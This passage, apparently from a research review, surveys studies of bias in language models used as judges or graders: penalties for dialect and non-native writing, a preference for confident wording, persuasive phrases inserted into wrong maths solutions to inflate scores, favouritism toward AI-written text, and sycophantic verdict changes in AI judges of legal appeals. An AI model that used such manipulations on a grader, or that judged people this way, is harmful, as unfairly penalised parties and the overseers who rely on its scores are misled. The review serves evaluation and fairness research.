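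Among essays in the same band (low, medium or high), the model scored speakers of four European languages higher than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On a five-point scale, the gap was 0.21 points for low essays, 0.33 for medium ones and 0.30 for high ones. The mix of first languages in the 480 separate essays used to train the model did not explain the gap. Korean and Spanish speakers had written about the same number of those essays, yet the model scored Korean speakers low and Spanish speakers high.

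This apparent favoritism could reflect real differences in quality because, as Gayed points out, the bands are broad. The high band runs from 4 to 5, so if German speakers mostly deserved a 5 and Japanese speakers a 4, an accurate model would score the German speakers higher.

Gayed's own figures give this explanation some support. The human raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band, 58% of the Hindi speakers' and 17% of the Japanese speakers'. Ranking all 11 language groups by the human ratings gives almost the same order as ranking them by the model's scores within each band. Hindi speakers are among the highest-scoring groups in both rankings, so the pattern is not simply a preference for Europeans. The exact human scores would show whether the explanation is right, but the public data do not include them.

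The bias can disappear when the test isn't measuring language. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, trained BERT, a small and older language model, to score short science answers by 13- and 14-year-olds in California. On the questions with the most answers, students still learning English typically scored 0.54 points out of 2 below other students when humans marked the answers. The gap was the same when a model trained on the natural mix of students marked them.

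The models did not distort the gap on questions with about 1,000 learners' answers either. With only about 200 answers, a model trained only on learners' answers gave the right score just over half the time. These specialized scorers learned from thousands of marked examples, which a general chatbot judging a dispute would not have. The comparison also treats the human marks as correct, so a model that exactly copied markers who were unfair to learners would still show no distortion.

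*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) suggests how unfair scores might arise in a general model that works from instructions alone. The model's scoring errors for non-native writers grew when it correctly identified them as non-native, though the pattern reversed in one set of essays. If the model's guess about the writer causes the increase, removing names from a file won't prevent it, because the model can make the same guess from the prose.

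### People and models on the same emails

Few studies give human judges and models the same test. Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026) did so in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, using emails in which learners of Japanese made or declined requests, along with rewrites by native speakers. The 1,536 native speakers who served as judges each read one email and rated its writer from 1 to 5 on measures of competence, warmth (which included trustworthiness) and fluency. Six models then rated 145 pairs of emails on the same scales, one email at a time.

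People rated the learners 1.11 points lower for fluency, 0.57 lower for competence and 0.49 lower for warmth. The lower fluency rating is accurate, but the lower competence and warmth ratings are a concern because poor grammar doesn't make a request for a longer deadline less competent or trustworthy.

All six models also rated the learners lower on all three scales. GPT-5.4, the most recent, rated them 0.95 points lower on fluency and 0.62 lower on competence, slightly larger penalties than people gave. On warmth, every model's penalty was smaller than the human one. The two smallest models had the smallest penalties overall, which is consistent with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that larger models were more prejudiced.

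Human raters treated learners much the same whether their first language was English, Chinese, French, Korean or Spanish, but the models distinguished between these groups on nearly every scale. Orita and colleagues suggest that the models respond to fine details of the text, while people react to the writer being foreign. If so, replacing a human adjudicator with a model could leave the average penalty for non-native writers about the same but change which of them bear it.

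The writer's competence came up in at most 11% of the models' written explanations for their ratings, even though the competence scores fell. The researchers counted keywords without checking the counts by hand, so the figure is rough. An overseer who read only the explanations could easily miss the penalty.

The native rewrites may have been a little more polite or formal than the originals, as well as more correct. That would affect both people and models, so it weakens the claim about grammar more than the comparison between people and models.

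### Two writers side by side

Most of these experiments gave the model one text or speaker at a time, but an adjudicator has to choose between two parties. How much a scoring penalty affects that choice depends on how close their cases are.

Suppose a judge model scores each side of a tenant's dispute out of 10, takes 0.9 points off the tenant for non-native phrasing, and gives the money to the side with the higher score. If the tenant's true lead is equally likely to be anything from −5 to +5 points, the tenant should win half of the disputes but will win only 41%. If the disputes are closer, with true leads from −2 to +2, the tenant will win only about 28%.

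Presenting the texts together can also increase the bias. When Kondapally and colleagues gave their three models both versions of a tweet at once, the gaps grew for most qualities. For DeepSeek-V3, Cohen's d rose by about 52% on average. The increase was not consistent in other versions of Llama. Retraining one model to give both versions the same score helped with some qualities when the model was given one tweet at a time, but was less reliable when it was given two. An evaluator who wants to know how a model will treat two parties should therefore test it with both parties' texts together.

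Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested for dialect bias in job recommendations. They took 350 passages from Wikipedia articles in seven regional varieties, including Bavarian and Low German, and made standard German versions. They showed ten models both versions, presented as the work of two writers. The models wrote a short profile of each writer and then recommended, for example, which one should visit a stall hiring psychiatrists and which a stall hiring farmworkers.

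GPT-5 Mini gave the dialect writer the job that needs less education in more than 95% of its decisions. Telling the models outright that someone writes in dialect usually made the bias worse. When a larger and a smaller model from the same family clearly differed in these decisions, the larger one was always more biased against dialect text.

Bui and colleagues also tested whether the models were simply treating dialect as bad spelling. They changed about half the words in the standard text at random, then asked the models to assign adjectives to the writer of this damaged text and the writer of the dialect text. The models generally linked negative qualities more strongly with the dialect than with the damaged text. They seem to treat dialect as a sign of what kind of person is writing.

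The 95% figure needs care because the models had to send one writer to each stall. If a model leans slightly but consistently towards one answer, a forced choice turns that leaning into a near-certainty. The same would happen in a deposit dispute if the model had to award the whole £400 to one side. If it could divide the money, the same leaning might change the award by a few pounds.

Neither of these two-writer experiments gave the model any facts that favored one side. A closer test would put the tenant's statement, written in two varieties of English, into deposit files where the evidence is strong, weak or evenly balanced. If dialect changed the award only in the balanced files, better evidence would protect a tenant from that effect. If it also changed the award in the files with strong evidence, a tenant with dated photographs of the carpet could still lose money for writing in dialect.

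## Tests with confident wording and AI-polished text

Confident wording is harder to test fairly than dialect, because hedges such as "may" and boosters such as "clearly" sometimes reflect how sure the writer really is. A tenant who writes that a stain "may have been there in March" could be unsure or just cautious by habit.

### Confident and cautious versions of the same paper

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested confident wording and native-like style on the same 504 papers, all submitted to the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They used 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers from each of 21 research areas. They removed the authors' names and then had Claude Opus 5 write the native-like, non-native-like, confident and cautious versions.

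The researchers illustrate the method with sentences from their own article. The original describes changing a paper's style "while preserving its underlying research content". The confident version keeps those words, and the cautious version changes them to "while seeking to preserve its underlying research content".

The original papers had 1.5 hedges and 1.9 boosters per 1,000 words. The confident versions had 0.8 hedges and 3.2 boosters, and the cautious ones had 13.6 hedges and 0.7 boosters. The cautious versions therefore differ much more from ordinary academic writing than the confident ones do.

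Six models reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers counted a rating above 4.5 as an acceptance.

| Reviewing model | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Ratio | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious | Ratio, native-like to non-native-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 2.7 | 5.6% | 1.0% | 1.3 |
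| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 7.0 | 21.0% | 2.8% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 1.3 | 15.1% | 10.1% | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 6.0 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 3.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 2.9 | 19.6% | 7.9% | 1.1 |

The remaining papers were ties. All six models scored the confident version higher significantly more often, while no model had a significant preference between native-like and non-native-like writing.

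Confident wording raised a paper's chance of acceptance by Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 18.2 percentage points (21.0 − 2.8). The average score rose only from 4.2 to 4.6, but this crossed the acceptance threshold. Gemma 3 favored confidently worded papers almost as often, but its decisions hardly changed because it rated nearly everything far above the threshold.

The models also scored soundness, significance, evidence and clarity separately. Native-like writing raised the clarity score for four of the six models and left the other three scores largely unchanged, which is reasonable. Confident writing raised the soundness, significance and evidence scores for all six, so the models seem to have treated confident wording as a sign of better science.

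Checking a model against human reviewers would not have revealed this preference for confident papers. On the original papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human scores more closely than human reviewers agreed with each other (0.88 against 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet it had the strongest preference of the models tested.

### Hedges matter more than boosters

The confident and cautious versions differ in both hedges and boosters, so the researchers edited them further to find out which mattered. They did this for all 504 papers with three of the models.

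Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the version without the added hedges a higher score for 39% of papers and the version with them a higher score for 6%. Removing the added boosters made a significant difference only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and that difference was smaller (23% against 14%).

Adding boosters to the cautious versions also lowered the scores from all three models. Similarly, in the courtroom tapes of Conley and colleagues, the less convincing witness used more words like "definitely". A simpler explanation is that the researchers inserted the words by rule from word lists, and a sentence that contains both "clearly" and "may" can sound confused. Some of the penalty for added hedges could have the same cause.

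Comparing the rewrites with the original papers also suggests that hedging lowers scores more than confident wording raises them. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them significantly lower. A very cautious author could therefore gain by cutting hedges, but one who already writes with ordinary confidence would gain little from adding "clearly".

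The researchers combined confident wording and native-like English in different ways for 126 papers. All six models favored the confident, non-native-like version more often than the cautious, native-like one, and the difference was significant for four. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 24% of papers and the cautious version higher for 4%. When one version was both confident and native-like, Gemma 3 preferred it 9.1 times as often as the other version.

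### Does the experiment measure bias?

The rewriting rules allowed no grammatical errors, even in the non-native-like versions, which differed mainly in their narrower vocabulary and less varied sentences. The small effect of native-like style was therefore measured against publishable second-language English, not against writing like a tenant's halting statement. It is compatible with the penalties for non-native phrasing that other researchers found in essay grading.

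When the researchers told the models to give substantial weight to writing style, GPT-5.5 preferred the native-like version 6.8 times as often and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4.3 times as often. So these models could detect the difference in style, but it mostly didn't affect their overall ratings unless they were told to consider it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 still preferred confident versions 8.8 times as often as hedged ones when a shorter prompt left out the standard instruction not to give "unwarranted benefit of the doubt to vague or unconvincing sections". That line might have contributed to the preference under the standard prompt, since a hedged paper can easily seem vague. None of the prompts asked the model to disregard confidence, so the experiment can't show whether such an instruction would help.

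Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewrites, so a bias toward text by another Claude model can't explain Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference between the two rewritten versions. But the results describe only one model's idea of cautious writing, which had about nine times the usual number of hedges.

The most serious objection is that hedges carry information. "While seeking to preserve" is a weaker claim than "while preserving". If authors hedge more when their evidence is weak, a reviewer who has learned this would be right to treat hedges as a warning, just as a judge can reasonably treat a strong brief as a sign of a good case. The numbers and results in these papers did not change, so a reviewer who checked them would have needed that warning less. But human reviewers had scored only the originals, so we don't know whether they would also have marked down the cautious versions.

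Even if the penalty for hedging is partly justified on average, it is unfair to people who hedge out of care or politeness. A tenant who writes "I think the stain was there when I moved in" for that reason would lose to a landlord who is no better informed but never says "I think". If people learned that the adjudicator worked this way, honest parties would have a reason to overstate their certainty.

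### Persuasive phrases added to wrong answers

A wrong answer in mathematics stays wrong however its author presents it, so tests that use mathematics avoid the problem of hedges. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors to questions from six sets of mathematics problems, and people then checked the solutions. They added a persuasive phrase to each solution and asked 14 models to score it from 0 to 5 for correctness.

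The phrases were of seven kinds: claims of majority support ("Approximately 93% of people agree with this mathematical solution"), citations of an expert, flattery of the grader, pleas for pity, emphasis on the writer's effort, appeals to the grader's identity as a logical model, and claims that the grader had approved similar reasoning before (*consistency*).

Consistency phrases raised scores more than any other single kind of phrase. On one set of problems, they raised GPT-3.5's average score for wrong solutions from 3.88 to 4.19. They also raised Qwen 2.5 72B's scores on all six sets, by 3% to 5%. Combining two kinds of phrase had a larger effect, raising another model's score on one set from 3.02 to 3.34.

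The researchers concluded that every model they tested was vulnerable, but their results for GPT-4o were mixed. Its scores rose in 14 of the 42 combinations of phrase and problem set and fell in the other 28. The claim of majority support lowered its scores on all six sets, by up to 6.5%. The paper's average effect for each kind of phrase counts only the cases in which scores rose, so it overstates how well the phrases worked.

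Hwang and colleagues also had Qwen 2.5 14B compare pairs of solutions to 100 problems. Solutions from one set won 36% of the time without persuasive phrases and 42% with consistency phrases. With so few problems, chance could account for some of the difference. Telling the model to ignore attempts at persuasion reduced the effect of some phrases but not others. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to increase the effect, because the persuasive claims appeared in its reasoning.

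These models are now old, and the phrases are closer to manipulation than to good writing. Few articulate people would remind an adjudicator of its "past assessments". The expert phrase is different because an expert's opinion can be evidence in a real dispute. An adjudicator should ask for the expert's report before giving the claim any weight.

### A shared taste for AI-written text

Many people now have a language model write or polish their text. If the judge is also a language model, it may rate that text above equivalent human writing. Researchers call a model's tendency to favor its own text or text by similar models *self-preference*.

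*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024, later published in PNAS) tested this with descriptions of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films. Each item had one description by a person and one by each of five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The same models then chose between the human description and a model's, seeing each pair in both orders.

The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. The models' preference therefore doesn't simply reflect which descriptions people consider better.

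Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to ask whether each model favored its own text in particular. The results form a grid, with the model that wrote the description on one side and the model that chose on the other. Żatuchin calculated:

own-model premium = average share for a model judging its own text − average share for a model judging another model's text

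For products, the models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, the rate was 1.9 percentage points higher for a model's own text than for other models' text, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. A five-point difference would almost certainly have shown up in the data. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and declares this interest, but the analysis uses public data.

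So these five models mainly shared a preference for AI-written text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) suggests that models favor their own text because it is easy for them to predict. Models learn from much of the same material, so text that is predictable to one is probably predictable to the others.

Layout may also contribute. In Soumik's formatting tests, four of the five judge models chose the formatted version for 73% to 97% of 30 pairs, while two people who judged the same pairs chose it 57% of the time on average. A party who pastes in a chatbot's headings and bullet points could gain an advantage with a machine adjudicator but hardly any with a human one.

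Later results are mixed. Żatuchin cites studies in which judge models favored text from other models in their own family by about 3 to 12 points. He also cites Yang and colleagues, who tested 20 judge models on pairs of equally good texts and found that eight favored their own text while nine marked it down.

### AI-written résumés

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether language models prefer their own writing in job applications. They collected 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. They removed the short candidate summary at the start of each résumé, had a model write a new one from the rest, and asked the same model to choose the stronger of the two.

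Bias here is the probability that a model picked its own summary minus the probability that it picked the human one, after adjusting for features such as length and tone. For the larger models, it ranged from 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had a bias of 82 points, which means it picked its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

Part of this gap may reflect fair judgment. The instructions asked for the stronger summary, judged by how it presented skills and experience, so a model that chose the better-written one followed the instructions. Some of the human summaries were also very poor, and the shortest had three words. A summary written from the full résumé could also mention qualifications that the candidate's own summary left out.

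Two checks suggest that these explanations don't fully account for the models' preference for their own summaries. When models only polished the human summary instead of writing a new one, most still preferred their own version, though less strongly. In the other check, people compared some of the pairs without knowing who had written each summary. Even where they judged the human summary better, the three models in this comparison consistently chose their own.

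The models' preference for their own text over another model's was weaker and less consistent. GPT-4o favored DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. When the researchers used human judgments to adjust for quality, no preference for one model's text over another's was statistically significant. This fits Żatuchin's finding that models mainly prefer the same kinds of text.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists. They entered two résumés for each of five candidates, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary written by the judge model, and had the model choose four of the ten. Depending on the occupation, résumés with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist.

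Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced GPT-4o's gap from 82 to 61 points and Llama 3.3's from 79 to 30. A majority vote with two much smaller models reduced the gaps to 30 and 23. But the small models may show little bias partly because they can't distinguish good summaries from bad ones, so a test of this remedy should also check whether the panel still picks the better candidate.

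### How access to a good model becomes an advantage

The formula that links scores to choices can also show how a taste for AI-written text affects a dispute. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, add a term for the judge's bias:

P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + b))

Here d is how much better A really is, and b is the judge's bias towards A. Suppose the landlord has the slightly weaker case, with d = −0.5 (the figures are invented). An unbiased judge would side with the landlord 38% of the time. If the landlord's agent uses a model whose style the judge favors, with b = 0.5, the chance rises to 50%. If the tenant uses the same model, the two biases cancel and the landlord's chance falls back to 38%.

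The cost of gaining this advantage depends on what AI judges prefer. If they like AI-written text in general, almost any chatbot will do, and people who write for themselves lose out. If each judge strongly prefers its own text, a party gains by finding out which model the adjudicator uses and paying for access to it. The evidence so far points mostly to a general preference, which is cheaper to exploit.

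The choice of model can still matter when everyone uses AI. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, 2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models, all available through online services, also scored the applications. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, were small enough to run on a laptop and represented the tools of applicants without a paid subscription.

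Applications with letters by the small models did worst. In comparisons of the same candidate with two different letters, the version with Llama's letter won 36% of the time and the one with Gemini 3.5 Flash's won 56%. The researchers then gave every strong candidate a letter by Llama and every weaker candidate a letter by DeepSeek V3.2. About two more of the 25 strong candidates lost their places than when everyone used Llama.

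That is an extreme case, since in practice strong candidates wouldn't all have the worst tool. Many people without a subscription can use free versions of online chatbots, so the contrast with laptop models probably overstates the effect of money. The newer model also wasn't always better. When the judges read only the letters, they preferred those by GPT-4o mini to those by its successor, GPT-5 mini.

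The best writer's advantage fell from 0.45 to 0.12 points on a ten-point scale when the judges could also read the candidate's CV. Facts about the candidate left less room for the letter to influence the score. Dated photographs and an inventory might similarly limit the effect of polished prose in a deposit dispute.

Pagan and colleagues also measured which features of a letter the judges rewarded. The strongest by far was how closely its wording matched the job advertisement, followed by how readable it was. Features like these explained almost all of the differences between writers, so the judges were probably not responding to a hidden mark of a particular model. Applicants can match the advertisement's wording by hand if they know it is rewarded, but those with the least help are the least likely to know.

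### Putting every submission into one style

An obvious remedy is to rewrite both submissions in the same style before the judge reads them. Chen and colleagues tested this on pairs of answers to everyday requests. They measured self-preference as the share of comparisons in which a judge model chose its own answer, minus the share in which a panel of other strong models chose that same answer. Subtracting the panel's share helps separate self-preference from cases where the judge's own answer really is better.

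DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote both answers in an "attractive" or a humorous style:

| Judge model | Style after rewriting | Self-preference before | Self-preference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 18.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 3.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Humorous | 8.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Humorous | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |

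Rewriting reduced the bias by 30% to 61% but did not remove it. The remaining preference may come from the content of the answers, such as which points a model includes. A humorous style would not suit a deposit dispute, and the experiment does not show how well a plain style would work.

Rewriting helps less when the judge can't follow a person's reasoning. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes 72 mathematics answers by students that a judge model had misgraded by at least two points. The researchers put the answers into a standard format without changing the logic, and the model still misgraded 88.9% of them just as badly. They had picked the hardest cases, so the figure is not typical. But a rewrite might not help a tenant who tells events out of order or leaves out a step that seems too obvious to mention.

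A rewriter can also change the substance of a party's case. It may turn "I think the stain was there" into "the stain was there", which makes the tenant sound more certain than they are. Or it may keep "I think" when the tenant was certain and only being polite. If it fills a gap in an argument, it helps the party whose argument was incomplete. The cautious papers in the peer-review experiment show that a claim can easily shift even when a strong model has detailed instructions to preserve it.

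Another approach is to leave the text unchanged and give the judge a warning about its style. Ji and colleagues trained a small add-on that labels the style of a research idea, estimates how far it departs from neutral writing, and produces a warning about what to discount. They then paired strong ideas in plain prose with weak ideas in persuasive prose. The judge scored the strong idea higher in 55% of pairs without the warning and in 90% with it.

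The warning only slightly reduced the effect of style on the scores, from 0.57 to 0.50 on the researchers' index. Most of the improvement came from recognizing weak content. The weak ideas were doctored versions of good ones, so the add-on may have learned to detect signs of doctoring that real submissions would not contain.

To avoid guessing what a hedge means, an adjudicator could ask both parties whether they saw each disputed fact themselves, heard it from someone else or worked it out. The tenant's "I think" would then become "I saw the stain on the day I moved in" or "a neighbor told me about it", and the adjudicator could weigh the source of the claim instead of its tone. None of these experiments tested that approach.

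## Trials in which advocates of unequal skill argue before an AI judge

Most of the tests so far gave a model the same content in different wordings. In a real dispute the content differs too, because a better advocate usually finds stronger arguments as well as better wording. Suttle and Lillis let both vary by having stronger and weaker AI advocates argue the same appeals. They assigned the advocates to the parties at random and counted how often AI judges sided with each advocate.

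### Fifteen appeals and four advocates

The researchers wanted questions on which a good argument could reasonably change the answer, because a competent judge should get an easy question right whatever the advocates write. They chose 15 appeals in which at least one of the human judges had dissented, five each from the US federal appeals courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. Because these cases have no agreed right answer, the study can measure what influences the AI judges' decisions but not how often those decisions are wrong.

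OpenAI's model o1 summarized the facts of the cases and the real lawyers' arguments. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro served as advocates. They were told to write the strongest honest argument for a given party in up to 300 words, both with and without the real lawyers' arguments to draw on. Each advocate wrote five arguments per party under each condition in each of the 15 cases, for a total of 300 arguments per advocate and 1,200 overall.

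In each trial, a judge model read the facts, the central legal question and one argument for each party, each written by a different advocate, and then named the winner. The advocates wrote separately, so neither could reply to the other. The researchers tested 20 judge configurations, running most models twice, once with more reasoning before the verdict and once with less. Every configuration decided the same randomly drawn matchups, for about 24,000 trials in total.

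### How to score a judge

Suttle and Lillis define a judge's *pairwise persuadability* for two advocates as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won against the other, and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the score is |75 − 25| / 200 = 0.25, the difference between a 75% win rate and an even 50%. The score is 0 if the advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one wins every trial.

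If the stronger advocate wins 75% of trials, a party's average chance of winning is 75% with the stronger advocate and 25% with the weaker one. Swapping the advocates therefore changes that chance by 50 percentage points, twice the 25 points by which the stronger advocate's win rate exceeds 50%.

The *population persuadability* is the sum of |m₁ − m₂| over all six possible pairs of the four advocates, divided by twice the total number of trials.

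Neither score can be negative, so luck always pushes it upwards. Suppose a judge decides every case by tossing a coin. One advocate will still win slightly more often than the other, perhaps 54 trials to 46, and the formula counts this as 0.04 of persuadability. On average:

score of a coin-tossing judge ≈ 1 / √(2πn)

This comes to 0.04 at 100 trials per pair, roughly the number each judge decided under each condition. But subtracting 0.04 from every score would overcorrect when one advocate is much stronger than the other, because luck adds almost nothing in those cases.

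### How often the stronger advocate won

All 20 configurations scored above chance. Their population scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of the time on average. GPT-5.1 was the most persuasive advocate and GPT-4o the least. These two were usually each judge's most lopsided pair, and the stronger advocate in the most lopsided pair won 63% to 91% of the trials, depending on the judge.

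Even if a judge picked winners at random, one advocate would win about 58% of the time in the most lopsided of six pairs, so the 63% is less striking than it looks. But chance can't explain why judge after judge found the same advocate the weakest.

The most capable judges were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In their most unevenly matched pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate won 66% to 79% of the time, compared with about 90% when one of DeepSeek's models judged. Extra reasoning before the verdict made no consistent difference. All the models in the main trials date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

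These figures come from cases that divided senior judges. Advocacy would matter less in an ordinary deposit dispute with dated photographs, and Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, accepts that other cases, areas of law or instructions might give different results. The gap in skill was between an older model and a newer one from the same company, and a party could create a similar gap just by paying for a better chatbot.

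### Independent judgment or guesswork?

A low score can come from a judge with a settled view of each case or from one that guesses.

The AI judges differed in how consistently they picked the same party in repeated trials of the same case. When the advocates worked without the real lawyers' arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning allowance, had a statistically significant preference for one party in 13 of the 15 cases, while GPT-5-nano, a small model, had one in eight when it did minimal reasoning. When the advocates had the lawyers' arguments, the counts were 12 and six.

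Suttle and Lillis also repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties in the opposite order, about 116 trials for each judge. This changed between 11% and 58% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. Seven of the 20 configurations significantly favored one position, five of them the party they read about second. In the other 13, changes in each direction roughly cancelled out.

Some of these changes are ordinary inconsistency. When judges decided the cases repeatedly without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual verdict 92% of the time. At that rate, two runs can disagree in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15%, of cases, so inconsistency alone could account for the 11% of its verdicts that changed when the order was reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual verdict 97% of the time, so two runs should disagree in at most 6% of cases, but reversing the order changed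 18% of its verdicts. The comparison is rough because a judge may be more or less consistent when it has arguments to read, but order does seem to matter for Claude.

The most informative check was a one-sided trial. Each judge first decided a case without hearing any argument, then decided it again after reading only GPT-5.1's argument for the party it had ruled against. A judge that is swayed by whatever it reads should switch its ruling more often than one with a firm view.

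| Judge | Population score | Stronger advocate's win rate, most lopsided pair | Verdicts changed by reversing the order | Verdicts changed by a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 0.11 | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 0.11 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.10 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 0.19 | 90% | 16% | 76% |
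| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.12 | 72% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 63% | 58% | 82% |

The first two columns of figures come from trials without the real lawyers' arguments. Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro before the later tests, so the last two columns give results for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The three most capable models rarely changed their verdict after reading only the other side's argument, so their low scores probably reflect views of their own. GPT-5-nano changed its verdict 82% of the time, yet hardly favored the stronger advocate when it read both arguments. It seems to be persuaded by almost any argument but unable to tell which of two is better. DeepSeek's model also changed its verdict after one-sided arguments, but it could clearly distinguish between the advocates, since it sided with the stronger one nearly every time.

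An evaluator who looked only for the least persuadable judge would have picked GPT-5-nano, the configuration whose verdicts depended most on the order of the parties.

How an argument is presented can also affect the verdict. In another version of the one-sided trial, the judge was shown its own earlier verdict, followed by a message from the user arguing the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 55% of the time in this version, up from 11%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to side with the user, and think that hearing two opposing parties largely neutralizes it.

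### Better law or better rhetoric?

Suttle and Lillis also looked at whether the stronger advocate won by finding better points or by making the same points more smoothly.

In one condition, they gave the advocates the real lawyers' arguments to supply any points that a weaker advocate would miss. If missing points explained GPT-4o's losses, the gap between the advocates should have shrunk. Population scores fell for 14 of the 20 configurations, but only slightly, and no fall was statistically significant.

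A more direct test had each advocate argue against a copy of itself, with only one copy given the lawyers' arguments. The copy with the arguments won more often in all eight combinations of two advocates and four judges. The arguments helped GPT-4o more than GPT-5.1. The copy that had them won 56% to 68% of trials with GPT-4o and 51% to 59% with GPT-5.1. We would expect this if GPT-4o missed more points when working alone.

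The researchers put the probability of eight wins out of eight by chance at about 0.4%, treating the eight results as independent. But the four judges seem to have decided largely the same matchups, so a lucky draw of arguments would have affected all four judges' results.

The stronger advocate kept most of its advantage even when both advocates had the lawyers' arguments. Some or all of the remaining advantage could reflect legal skill rather than style, because an advocate still has to choose among the arguments, apply them to the facts and deal with the obvious objections.

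The judge was less persuadable on the Irish cases than on the US ones in 34 of 40 comparisons (20 configurations under two conditions). For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 with extra reasoning scored 0.26 on the US cases and 0.08 on the Irish ones. This is the opposite of what would be expected if models were easier to persuade where they know less of the law, since the Irish cases are probably the least familiar.

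The judges may recognize a good legal argument more easily in a system they know, which would mean that they respond to content. Or the stronger advocates may have less of an edge in Irish law because they don't know it well either. The data are also limited. Each country supplied only five cases, and splitting the trials this way left about 32 for each pair of advocates. A judge that decided at random would score about 0.07 on so few trials, and many of the Irish scores are close to that.

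The number of points an advocate made explains little of its success. GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, made 3.8 points per argument on average, and GPT-4o, the weakest, made 3.7. Among the judges, all four configurations of Qwen favored the advocate who made more points, while Gemini 3 Pro favored the one who made fewer.

The kind of argument may matter more. GPT-4o based 66% of its arguments mainly on the law's purpose and 14% mainly on its wording. GPT-5.1 relied on each about equally (36% and 35%). Arguments based mainly on wording won more often.

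Advocates may argue from purpose when the wording is against them, so a weak case could explain both the choice of argument and the loss. But all four advocates argued both sides of the same cases, so GPT-5.1's readiness to argue from the wording, which is a matter of content, is plausibly part of its advantage. The labels are uncertain because Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned most of them and agreed with the human labels for the main argument only half the time.

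Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and picked the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, barely more than if both had guessed. Both ranked GPT-5.1 first. The judge models consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did. GPT-4o won 44% of its comparisons with one graduate and 49% with the other, while Gemini 3 Pro came last or nearly last with both.

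The judge models may therefore be responding to something lawyers don't value, such as the style of newer language models. Or they may detect legal strengths that two recent graduates missed. Each graduate judged each advocate only 90 times, which gives a margin of error of about ten points, so their disagreement with the models is uncertain.

The evidence suggests that legal content has some effect, but it can't show how much. An experiment could come closer to measuring this by having GPT-4o write up the points GPT-5.1 chose, and GPT-5.1 write up GPT-4o's. If the judges favored GPT-5.1's points in GPT-4o's prose, that would indicate that GPT-5.1 succeeded mainly because of the points it chose. If they favored GPT-5.1's prose even when it presented GPT-4o's points, parties who write badly would have more reason to worry.

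More rhetoric does not always help. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) collected 432,000 decisions from 20 models acting as jurors in criminal cases, keeping the case the same and changing what the defendant said in court. Emotional appeals could harm the defendant, because the simulated jurors might take them as a sign of guilt or inconsistency.

### How models and people rate the same speeches

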